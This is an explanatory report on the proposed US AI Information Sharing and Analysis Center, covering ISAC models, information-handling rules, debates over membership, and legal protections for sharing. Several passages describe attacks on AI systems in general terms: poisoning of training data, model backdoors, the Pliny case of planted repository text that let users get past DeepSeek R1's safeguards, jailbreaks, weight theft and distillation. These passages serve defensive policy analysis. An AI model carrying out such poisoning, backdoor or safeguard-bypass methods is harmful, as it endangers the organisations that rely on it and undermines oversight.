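# The proposed US AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC)

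## What the AI Action Plan proposed and what an ISAC is

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information about security threats that involve artificial intelligence. The proposal adapts the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) that American industries began to set up in 1999. Banks, hospitals, electricity companies and others each have an ISAC, through which members warn one another about the attacks they are seeing. The AI-ISAC would focus on a technology, while each existing center serves one industry or one kind of organization.

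### The proposal

The whole AI-ISAC proposal is one sentence in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of recommendations for federal agencies. The plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The sentence is in the infrastructure pillar, under the heading "Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity". Critical infrastructure is the government's term for the sectors it treats as essential to the country, such as energy, finance, water and health care.

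In the AI Action Plan, the White House reasoned that AI systems are becoming more useful to both attackers and defenders as they get better at writing software. It added that many infrastructure owners have little money for defense and that AI tools could help them keep up, but that adopting AI also gives attackers a new target. The first of the plan's three recommendations on this issue is to create an AI-ISAC.

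The center would be "led by DHS", the Department of Homeland Security. DHS contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the national civilian agency for cyber defense, though the quoted sentence does not mention CISA. DHS's formal role makes it the obvious choice. At an April 2026 House hearing where Space ISAC board chair Samuel Visner (2026) also testified, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies counted DHS as lead or joint lead agency for 10 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

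Two other bodies would collaborate: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from within the White House. The plan also tasks CAISI with working with the companies that build the most capable models to evaluate them for national security risks. CAISI would presumably bring knowledge of how the models themselves fail.

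The center would "promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence". Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how, and what traces they leave. The White House did not define "AI-security" in that passage, and "promote" could mean that DHS would run its own exchange or get existing ones to carry more information about AI.

The AI-ISAC would support information sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", so a bank and a water utility would use the same center. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a specific sector.

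The sentence contains nothing about who could join, who would pay, what legal authority the center would have, or when DHS should have it running. Even people who want an AI-ISAC have disagreed about who should belong to it.

The two recommendations listed with the AI-ISAC are nearly as brief. The first is for DHS to issue and maintain guidance for private companies on "remediating and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats". The second is for federal agencies to share the AI vulnerabilities they know of with the private sector "as appropriate", in a consolidated way. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, and a threat is someone or something that might exploit it. The White House wanted agencies to use "existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms" for vulnerabilities but wanted a new center for threats. It did not explain why the existing channels would not also work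 for threats.

The plan's proposals are not law. The White House (2025) described the plan's objective as "to articulate policy recommendations" that the administration could deliver. President Trump signed three executive orders to accompany it, and CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that these put some of the recommendations into operation. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the orders' subjects as "woke AI" in the federal government, permits for data centers and exports of American AI. None of the orders covers the AI-ISAC, so its creation depended on DHS acting with the powers and money it already had, or on further instructions from the president or Congress.

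### Who owns and runs an ISAC

ISACs go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed on May 22, 1998. The directive told federal officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure to create a private center to gather and analyze threat information. Industry was to design the center in consultation with the government. The directive offered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a possible model. Under that model, the center would have deep technical expertise and no regulatory or law enforcement role.

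According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, the government went on to ask each sector to establish its own center, and some existed by 1999. MITRE (2017), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, reports that the first sectors to do so were financial services, information technology, electricity and water. The centers coordinate through the National Council of ISACs, which now has 28 member organizations.

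Most ISACs are private nonprofits that depend on membership fees. The Space ISAC, which dates from 2019 and has more than 120 members, follows this model. Visner testified that its industry and academic members lead it and provide most of its funding. It works with government agencies through written agreements but does not answer to them.

The main exception has been CISA's help to state and local governments. In March 2025, CISA confirmed that it would cut $10 million a year from its funding for the nonprofit that manages two ISACs, one for states and localities and one for election offices. Denise Anderson, chair of the National Council of ISACs, says in Health-ISAC's *CISA cuts $10 million annually from ISAC funding for states* that almost all other ISACs rely on dues and other revenue.

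The White House's proposal for an AI-ISAC "led by DHS" is odd, because companies own and run ISACs. The drafters may have meant only that DHS should convene the founders and then step back, as the government did after 1998, but the wording also allows DHS to run the center itself.

### What members share, and who sees it

Members of an ISAC can share several kinds of information. The most basic is the indicator, which the *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a technical trace suggesting that an attack is coming, is under way or has already succeeded. Examples include a suspicious web address and the subject line of a malicious email. Members can also describe an attacker's habits, including which tools the group prefers, in what order it works and how it gets in. The banks' center, FS-ISAC, also invites detection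 scripts, lessons from past incidents and reports of unpublished software flaws, according to its *Operating Rules*.

Companies hesitate to hand over this material, because it can embarrass them or show an attacker how their defenses work. ISACs deal with the problem partly by removing names and partly by labeling. The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme that security teams use around the world. The sender picks a color, and the color sets how far the recipient may pass the information on. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) gives simplified definitions:

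| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only those in the original exchange |
| AMBER+STRICT | People inside the recipient's organization |
| AMBER | People with a need to know in the recipient's organization, and those who depend on it for cybersecurity information |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community of peers and partners, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

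CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol* (2022) makes clear that the labels have no legal force of their own. An ISAC can make them binding by contract. Every bank that joins FS-ISAC signs an agreement that incorporates the handling rules, and it must still follow them after it leaves.

### One phishing report, step by step

Suppose a clerk at a mid-sized bank gets a phishing email. It seems to come from the bank's payroll supplier, but it links to a fake login page meant to steal the clerk's password. The clerk is suspicious and forwards the email to the bank's security team.

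The team picks out the details that another bank could search for: the address of the fake page, the domain the email came from, the subject line, and the digital fingerprint of an attached file. Someone enters them in Share, FS-ISAC's application for members, and chooses a label. FS-ISAC treats a report without a label as AMBER.

Software first confirms that the report comes from a member, extracts the indicators, and checks them against commercial services and earlier reports. FS-ISAC's *FAQs* explain that each indicator then gets a confidence score and an alert goes straight to members. The alert includes a notice that no analyst has reviewed it yet, and it names the bank only if the bank has explicitly agreed.

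FS-ISAC's analysts can then investigate the report further. If they find that the fake page sits on a server that two other banks reported the week before, they can publish a second alert describing a campaign against several banks and what the attackers seem to want.

Meanwhile, a second bank that subscribes to FS-ISAC's automated feed has received the indicators in a form its systems can read. It blocks the domain before the email reaches any of its staff. Sharing of this kind allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase NIST credits to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security.

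The second bank may share an AMBER alert with employees who need it and with contractors who have a duty to keep it confidential. It may not forward the alert to a hospital, even if the same attackers are likely to target hospitals next, unless the first bank marked the alert GREEN or gives permission later. ISACs exchange information through their national council, but sending a warning from one industry to another still requires this extra step. An AI-ISAC would face the same difficulty from the start, since its stated purpose is to carry warnings between sectors.

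FS-ISAC limits what the government sees of a member's report. It has two liaisons at CISA's operations center who help bring government warnings to the banks, but its *Incident Response* promises that no member's intelligence goes to a public agency without the member's approval. FS-ISAC also keeps regulators out of its channels, except for specifically authorized staff who need the information, for instance to protect the regulator's own systems. A bank can therefore report a near miss to FS-ISAC without automatically informing its supervisor. A court can still order whoever holds the report to disclose it. The holder must then make reasonable efforts, where the law allows, to warn FS-ISAC in advance, so that FS-ISAC and the affected parties can try to block or narrow the disclosure.

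Readers tend to trust anonymous reports less, and NIST notes that when two of them agree, a reader may be unable to tell whether two organizations saw the attack or one organization reported it twice. Alerts are also useful only to the extent that recipients can act on them. FS-ISAC has a separate category for American banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets that want only the critical warnings. Many of the infrastructure owners that the White House had in mind, with their "limited financial resources", would probably want something similar from an AI-ISAC.

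### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

Members would send an AI-ISAC "AI-security threat information." The White House did not define this term, which could mean either of two things, or both.

An *attack on an AI system* targets the AI itself. The plan's example is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or misleading examples in the data a model learns from. A water utility, for instance, might train a model on past sensor readings to raise an alarm when something looks wrong. An attacker who can alter those records could teach the model that a dangerous chemical level is normal, so that it would raise no alarm at that level, even though nobody had broken into the control room.

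An *AI-enabled attack* is one in which the attacker uses AI as a tool against any target, including one that has no AI. For example, Montgomery told the House subcommittee that North Korean operatives have got inside Fortune 500 companies by stealing identities, using AI and posing as IT workers. The categories can overlap, since an attacker might use one AI system to break another, but most incidents will fall mainly under one.

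Early readers of the plan disagreed about whether the AI-ISAC would deal with attacks on AI systems or attacks that use AI. Cybersecurity Dive took this part of the plan to be about protecting infrastructure operators' AI systems from hackers. The technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, would rather have existing ISACs do the work. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* refers to an ISAC for "AI-driven threats", which sounds more like attacks that use AI. CyberScoop wrote of "AI-related threats", which covers both.

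The text slightly favors the narrower reading, which focuses on attacks on AI systems. Both neighboring recommendations concern flaws in AI, and the paragraph before them is about threats to AI systems. But the White House opened the same passage by describing AI as a tool of "cyber offense and defense", so the broader reading is hard to rule out.

The choice would change the center's daily work. If a language model had written the phishing email to the clerk, the bank would still have reported the same web address and subject line, and FS-ISAC could have handled them as before. The water utility would have no such address to report. Its useful evidence would be the altered records, the version of the model that learned from them, and the alarm that failed to sound. The people who most needed this information might be running the same model in a hospital or a power plant.

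## Whether AI needs an ISAC of its own

Organizations that join an ISAC usually have a lot in common. Banks, for example, run similar systems and attract the same thieves, so a warning from one is likely to help another. Organizations that use AI have much less in common. The table compares the AI-ISAC with three existing centers, including the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) for state and local governments.

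| Center | What unites the members | Who leads | Who pays | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | They are financial institutions | Its members, through a nonprofit | Member firms | Indicators, detection scripts, lessons from incidents, software flaws |
| IT-ISAC | They work in information technology | Probably its members, as at most ISACs | Probably its members | Threat intelligence of all kinds, with separate forums for AI |
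| MS-ISAC | They are state, local, tribal or territorial governments | A nonprofit, with a committee of members | Members; until September 2025, mainly the federal government | Ransomware alerts, indicators, defensive advice |
| AI-ISAC (proposed) | They use or build AI, in any critical sector | DHS, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office | Undecided | "AI-security threat information and intelligence" |

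A shared industry can hold a large group together. The ISAO Standards Organization, which supports information-sharing groups, reports that the financial sector's FS-ISAC has nearly 7,000 member institutions in more than 70 jurisdictions and is funded by its members. An AI-ISAC would need some other common interest. The most likely one is that many organizations depend on the same few AI models, so a flaw in one model could affect both a hospital and a pipeline operator.

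### What happened when federal money ran out

The MS-ISAC is the closest precedent for a center that depends on the federal government. Its federal support began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), and its services, including a security operations center, were free to members. Congress appropriated the money, and DHS passed it on through a contract with the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC, according to the nonprofit's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. When CISA cut the funding in March 2025, the nonprofit covered the gap for six months. CISA's agreement with the nonprofit expired on September 30, as the agency confirmed to SecureWorld (*Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model*, 2025), and the MS-ISAC began to charge fees.

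Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended and 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a loss of about 70%. Membership among states and territories fell from all 56 to 23. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access when it did. Kentucky left after deciding that membership was not worth the price.

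The harm is probably somewhat smaller than the drop in membership suggests, since some members may have joined only because it was free. John Gilligan, the nonprofit's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the center's incoming threat information is as good as before. He has a financial interest in saying so, because the nonprofit sells memberships, but the center still collects data from roughly 400,000 devices, only slightly fewer than before. So the center can still detect attacks fairly well, and the main loss is that thousands of local governments no longer get its warnings.

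An AI-ISAC could also lose its federal funding and have to charge fees, since it would be led by DHS, which canceled the MS-ISAC's funding. Fees would be an obstacle for the poorer infrastructure owners that the White House wanted to help, though not for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Discounts would only partly solve this problem. The Center for Internet Security gives free or cheaper membership to 254 of the 1,592 smallest jurisdictions in the MS-ISAC, and in 2025 it was spending about $1 million a month of its own money to keep the MS-ISAC running.

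### The IT-ISAC's objection

A new center would be worth this risk only if the existing ones could not do the job. The IT-ISAC argues that they can, but its four premises are much stronger for AI-enabled attacks than for attacks on AI systems.

The argument's opening claim, that AI is "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal", fairly describes AI-enabled attacks. But in an attack on an AI system, AI is the target, and the attacker may not have used AI at all.

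The next premise is that other tools have no ISAC, and nobody has set one up for phishing or custom malware. The IT-ISAC says that a key part of an ISAC's job is to look at all threats together and tell members which matter most, which a center that saw only AI-related threats could not do. This is a good reason not to build a separate center for AI-enabled attacks. The IT-ISAC could extend the point to attacks on AI systems, because databases, like AI, are used in every sector, and they have no ISAC. To answer that, supporters of an AI-ISAC would have to show that AI fails in ways that ordinary security channels handle badly. There is some reason to think it does, because a software company can usually fix a flaw by sending out corrected code, while the owner of a poisoned model may have to find the bad data and retrain the model.

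The IT-ISAC also says that sector ISACs already share information about AI threats, both with their members and with one another through the National Council of ISACs. The IT-ISAC has forums dedicated to these threats, and its technical committee often discusses them. It is in a position to know, but it gives no numbers or examples, and it says the other ISACs monitor "AI-enabled threats", which leaves out attacks on AI systems.

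Other ISACs have mostly spoken publicly about AI as a tool for their own work. At the RSAC security conference in 2026, leaders of the finance, health and retail centers discussed whether AI could speed up their alerts without making them less reliable. Denise Anderson said there that the National Council was considering a cross-sector AI group, but its subject would be how to use AI responsibly (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a pilot in which state and local governments use OpenAI's technology to find their own weaknesses. ISACs may well be sharing reports of attacks on AI systems in private, but there is little public sign of it.

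The last premise is that the government can already send ISACs whatever it knows. The IT-ISAC says "nothing" prevents this and that trusted processes for sharing sensitive intelligence are in place. This point applies to both kinds of attack when the government has the information, but the developer or a customer will often be the first to know about an attack on an AI system. The IT-ISAC adds that ISACs can also report to the government, but it does not explain how one AI developer would warn a rival.

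The IT-ISAC concludes from these premises that it "might be more effective" to use existing bodies. That seems right for AI-enabled attacks. It would also be right for attacks on AI systems if an existing body built up the expertise, and a specialist group inside the IT-ISAC would probably be cheaper than a new organization. The IT-ISAC has a stake in the answer, since a new center could compete with it for members and the government's attention.

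Others share the worry about duplication. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports a CISA official saying that the government does not want to copy what companies already have. In May 2026 ten trade associations, including TechNet and the Business Software Alliance, urged the administration to avoid "duplicating or fragmenting existing efforts". Their letter, the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), gives the IT-ISAC only slight support, because the passage on duplication is about security guidance and the letter does not mention the AI-ISAC. It also calls for more cooperation between AI developers, government and infrastructure owners.

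### An existing channel for attacks on AI

In January 2025, six months before the AI Action Plan, CISA published a playbook to help companies that develop, supply or use AI share information about security incidents and vulnerabilities "associated with AI systems". The IT-ISAC could have strengthened its case by citing the playbook, because it shows that the government already had a channel for the kind of attack on which the IT-ISAC's argument is weakest.

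The channel runs through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's program for working with companies and foreign governments on cyber defense. In the playbook, CISA tells these partners how to report a problem and what the agency may do with the report. About 150 AI specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape the playbook in two exercises, where they talked through a simulated incident. Microsoft hosted one exercise and the AI company Scale AI hosted the other. CISA promised to update the playbook regularly.

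Sharing under the playbook is voluntary, and instructions for reporting do not by themselves give companies a reason to report. The playbook also depends on CISA having the staff to analyze the reports it receives. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that the Trump administration had "dramatically downsized" the agency and reorganized its partnership programs. These changes weaken the case for relying on the playbook, but they do not support creating an AI-ISAC led by DHS, which would probably draw on the same staff.

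### The case for a new center

Several think tanks welcomed the AI-ISAC in the weeks after the plan came out, but said little about why it should be separate. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) lists it as a way to improve visibility into AI-related cyber threats. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Tews (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute expected it to exchange threat intelligence, vulnerability alerts and advice on fixes, and to present "a united front against AI-specific cyber threats". Neither paper considered whether the existing ISACs could do this.

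Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) came closer to arguing for a separate center. In IAPS's collection of reactions, Christopher Covino wrote that software makers had spent years putting features ahead of security, and that better information sharing could help AI avoid the same mistake. Joe O'Brien wanted the government to have a "nervous system" for AI threats, so that officials could see incidents and respond to a crisis. One center that received every report would be more likely to notice a pattern than a dozen that each received a few. But if the AI-ISAC copied FS-ISAC's rules, members could keep their reports from public agencies.

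Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for a new body in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by authors from the security company Irregular, the RAND Corporation and several other organizations. They argue that existing channels were not built to collect reports of AI incidents, remove sensitive details and share the rest among competing AI companies. As a result, when one company discovers an attack, the others often don't learn of it until it happens again.

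They give three reasons why AI is harder than other fields. First, a handful of companies hold most of the important security knowledge, and they have few established practices for sharing it with one another or with their customers. Second, models change so fast that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months, so a slow warning is of little use. Third, analysts need to understand both machine learning and cybersecurity, and few people do. A single center could pool those analysts, whereas 28 sector ISACs would have to compete for them.

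This directly answers the IT-ISAC's claim that the work is already being done, at least for attacks on AI systems. It would be more convincing with an example, but Gekker and colleagues describe no attack that hit a second company because the first had no way to warn it. They also acknowledge that part of the structure exists, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinates some of the leading AI companies, but they find gaps in its membership and in how deeply it deals with security.

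Gekker and colleagues would also accept an "equivalent body" to an ISAC, and they discuss forums convened by the government and groups run by industry. They want AI security to build on existing institutions and to add new ones only where AI's risks "genuinely demand them". The IT-ISAC could agree with that principle. The two sides disagree about whether sharing among AI companies requires a new institution, and Gekker and colleagues have the better argument. But their argument supports a center for AI developers, and is much less relevant to whether a water utility needs a second ISAC.

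### What the expert ranking shows

Gekker and colleagues also asked experts to rank priorities for AI security. "Information and incident sharing" came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The details of the results support an AI-ISAC less strongly than these rankings appear to.

The researchers began with five interviews, after inviting 30 people, and drew up a list of possible projects. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added projects and scored each one for importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work. They combined the results in a formula:

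*cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))*

After the scoring, the researchers merged three projects into the single priority on sharing:

| Original project | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence on threats with AI labs | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| Recommendations on how to report AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 (7th) |
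| Better organizations for sharing, such as an "ISAC for AI" | 37.89 (7th) | 0.08 |

The merged priority's second place came from the project on government intelligence, which the IT-ISAC says the government could carry out today. Its cost-effectiveness rank came from the project on reporting incidents, which rose from seventh to sixth when the researchers adjusted the list. The project that names an ISAC ranked seventh in importance but well outside the top ten in cost-effectiveness. The tenth project on the final cost-effectiveness list scored 0.48. A project can score low because it is difficult, because others are already working on it, or both.

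Even the ISAC project's seventh-place ranking depended heavily on individual ratings. Before averaging, the researchers converted the scores of 1 to 5 into –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. The project's published average fits only one set of ratings, in which nine people scored it, with three giving it a 5 and four giving it a 4. The project would have ranked first if one of those 4s had been a 5, and would have dropped out of the top ten if one of the 5s had been a 4.

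Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small and recruited through professional networks, and that the conversion may exaggerate extreme ratings. They also warn that a search of public sources misses private work. The IT-ISAC's members-only forums are a likely example, and counting them would have lowered the ISAC project's cost-effectiveness further.

Some of the authors have a financial interest in the study's recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of the three own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the study. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure lists recommendations that could bring these companies business, such as standards for security testing, but it does not list information sharing. RAND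 had independent reviewers check whether the method favored the authors' interests. The small number of raters is a bigger reason for caution about the ISAC project's rank than the authors' finances are.

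## Who would take part, what they would share and with what legal protection

Some supporters of an AI-ISAC expect it to serve the hospitals, power companies and other infrastructure operators that run AI systems. Others want it to serve the companies that build the models. The two groups see different attacks, so a center for only one could miss much of what the other knows.

### Users or developers

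The AI Action Plan's wording suggests that members would be users of AI rather than developers, because the center would serve the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and AI is not one of them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, read the plan this way and object that it leaves out frontier developers. They worry about secret changes to a model, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. A backdoor in a popular coding model could put flaws into software at thousands of organizations, and often only the developer would have the training records needed to trace it. They cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get past the model's safeguards.

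This reading of the plan may be too narrow, since information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and AI developers could arguably belong to it. But the plan doesn't explicitly include developers in the center.

Banerjee and Aarne propose an AI-ISAC made up of five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which operate data centers, and four government bodies (the National Security Agency, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence). The agencies would tell the companies who was behind an attack, which unpublished software flaws affected them and what operations were under way. The companies would share incident reports, technical details of new attacks and early signs of a campaign. A group this small could build trust quickly, but it includes no banks, hospitals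 or utilities, which would need another way to get its warnings.

The government could also bring developers in by making AI its own critical infrastructure sector. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for this in August 2026, with CISA as the lead agency. The new sector would include frontier models, data centers, AI chips and the platforms that serve models to customers. The nonprofit argues that so many organizations rely on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors.

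Designation as critical infrastructure would give AI companies a higher priority for federal help, much of it free, including incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence. It would also settle whether they could join the AI-ISAC, since they would then be part of a "critical infrastructure sector" as the plan uses the term. But an industry can have an ISAC without the designation, as space companies do while they ask to be made a sector. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that he expected frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, in a new sector or an existing one. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead.

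### What AI companies already share

Some developers already have an arrangement much like the one Banerjee and Aarne want. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious AI risks. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

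They share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning, and about threats from people trying to get into a model or manipulate it. They also share information about "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to test their own models for the same flaw. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" after the first year, but it gives no examples or numbers.

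xAI and Oracle are on Banerjee and Aarne's list but not in the pilot. DeepSeek is outside too, although an American center that included the National Security Agency would hardly admit it. The government and the companies that only use AI are also outside. The Forum plans to add more developers and is looking into sharing with the government. Banerjee and Aarne think it still lacks the legal protection that sensitive reports need. If so, the government could fix that for the Forum without founding a new center.

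### Three invented cases

Three invented cases show what each kind of center would catch.

In the poisoned forecast case, an electricity company uses a small supplier's model to predict the next day's demand. An attacker adds false meter readings to the training data, and the model starts to underestimate demand on cold evenings. The company finds out when it has to buy emergency power.

In the phishing case, an AI lab notices that a group of users is getting its model to write emails that impersonate banks' suppliers, and it bans their accounts.

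In the case of the copied model, a lab catches an intruder trying to download its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. In the same week, hundreds of new accounts send the model long series of questions, apparently to train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

| Invented case | Who holds the information | Who needs it | What the holder could safely share | Which center covers it |
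|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned forecast | The electricity company, perhaps its supplier | The supplier's other customers, and utilities with similar data | How the attacker got in, the model's version and the pattern of errors, but no household's readings | Users |
| Phishing accounts | The lab | Banks, and labs the attackers may try next | Fake web addresses, sample wording and the accounts' habits, but no innocent customer's prompts | Half each: developers for the labs, users for the banks |
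| Copied model | The lab and its cloud provider | Other labs, cloud providers and security agencies | The intruder's addresses and methods, and the pattern of questions, but not the model's design | Developers |

A developers' center would probably never hear about the poisoned forecast, because the supplier is too small to be a frontier developer. But the electricity industry's ISAC could warn other power companies. A users' AI-ISAC would add to that mainly if the supplier also sold its models outside the industry, for example to water companies or hospitals.

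The phishing accounts are a harder case because the lab may know about the attack before any bank does. FS-ISAC could warn thousands of banks within minutes, but the lab would need a way to alert FS-ISAC. The Forum's agreement does not clearly help, since its threat category concerns attacks on models. If the users had relied on a jailbreak, the lab could at least tell the Forum's other members about it.

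A center for AI users could do little about the copied model, because a user such as a hospital cannot act on the news. The Forum's members could warn one another about the intruder, but the pilot does not include the agencies best placed to identify the intruder.

Judging by these cases, a developers' center that could warn the existing sector ISACs would do more good than a separate center for users. That could change if poisoning of specialized models, like the electricity company's, turned out to be common.

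### Voluntary or compulsory sharing

A lab might prefer not to disclose an attempt to copy its model, particularly if the attempt succeeded. Both the AI Action Plan and the Forum rely on companies choosing to share. Earlier, in May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators had suggested that Congress consider an AI-focused ISAC to connect AI companies with the government. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, urged Congress to create one and require developers to contribute.

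The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed that the ISAC label any model above a numerical threshold as one "of national security concern". Developers of advanced systems would have to give the ISAC documents explaining their decisions before, during and after a model's training and release. The institute argued that competition pushes companies to release models quickly and monitor them too little.

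This is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but a weaker one for giving the job to an ISAC. An ISAC that classified its members' products would be acting almost as a regulator, and members might then tell it only what the law required. The Frontier Model Forum warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits, though the Forum's members have an interest in avoiding new duties.

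US cybersecurity law already separates mandatory reporting from voluntary sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that a 2022 law requires certain organizations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. A separate 2015 law protects companies that share warnings voluntarily. Congress could do the same for AI, with companies sending required documents to an agency and voluntary warnings to an ISAC.

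### Four legal obstacles

A company's lawyers may advise against sharing a warning even when the company wants to. In May 2000, a financial industry sharing group learned of the ILOVEYOU computer worm hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the episode to show the harm legal caution can do. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address this problem. The law deals with four obstacles that an AI-ISAC would also face.

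The first is antitrust law, which can make exchanges between competitors look like collusion. The 2015 law ties its antitrust exemption to preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. AI developers have more reason to worry than banks, because there are so few of them and technical details can be valuable. A lab that described how someone poisoned its training data might also reveal the data's source and how the lab filters it.

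Banerjee and Aarne argue that the existing exemption may not cover such reports. They want DHS to create a "safe harbor", a rule that a company meeting certain conditions is not breaking the law. DHS could publish its view of the 2015 law, but it probably could not create a new antitrust exemption without Congress.

Liability is the next obstacle, since customers or shareholders might sue a company over what it disclosed. The law protects companies from such lawsuits if they share in the ways it allows. CNAS notes that the protection is stronger when reports go through designated DHS channels, which is a practical argument for having DHS lead the AI-ISAC. A lab that sent the same report directly to CAISI, in the Commerce Department, might get less protection. The protection covers sharing but not the incident itself, so the electricity company's customers could still sue over a power cut.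 It also covers monitoring a network for threats but not operating defensive measures, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025).

Customer privacy may cause more trouble for AI companies than for banks. The Congressional Research Service says that companies must remove personal information before sharing, and that recent inspector general reviews found no violations. Removing it is fairly easy when the report is a list of web addresses, but prompts can contain anything a customer types, including medical histories and contracts. In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), CISA asks companies to share the prompt an attacker used and the model's response. The lab with the phishing accounts might have to remove the names of bank employees from the attackers' prompts, even though the banks would want those names so they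 could warn the employees.

Companies also fear that a regulator will use their reports against them. The 2015 law limits the government's use of shared information in regulatory enforcement and exempts that information from public records requests. A company can also share a document containing its lawyers' advice without losing the right to keep that advice confidential in court. But the law does not remove a separate duty to report, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a forum can trigger such a duty.

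### Whether the 2015 law covers AI

These protections apply only to a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". CISA confirmed in January 2025 that this limit also applies to information about AI. The law never mentions AI, but these terms are broad. The definition in Pillsbury's *“Cyber Threat Indicator,” as defined by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* includes information needed to describe a security vulnerability, a way to exploit one or "a method of defeating a security control".

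They fit the attempted theft of weights well, because the lab would be describing how an intruder got into its network. They also fit the fake web addresses from the phishing accounts, and probably the parts of the prompts that show how the attack worked. The poisoned forecast should qualify if the attacker broke into the company's records. The case is less clear if an attacker planted text on public websites and waited for a developer to collect it, as Pliny did, because nobody would have broken into anything.

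Distillation is the most doubtful case. The accounts may have paid for access and asked ordinary questions, though in suspicious numbers. The 2015 law excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service, so a lawyer could reasonably advise the lab not to rely on the law. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of questions and coordinated attempts to extract a model's answers. It also notes that DHS's guidance on the law, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI.

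The law clearly covers the ordinary cyber data that existing ISACs already share, but its coverage is least certain for the AI-specific data that would justify a new center. Clearer DHS guidance could help with poisoning, but Congress would probably have to act to cover distillation.

### A law that keeps expiring

As of early December 2026, the 2015 law is in force, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it. It first expired in September 2025, leaving companies without its protections for more than six weeks. Congress then restored it until January 30, 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and extended it to September 30. A law of September 2 set the current expiration date, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

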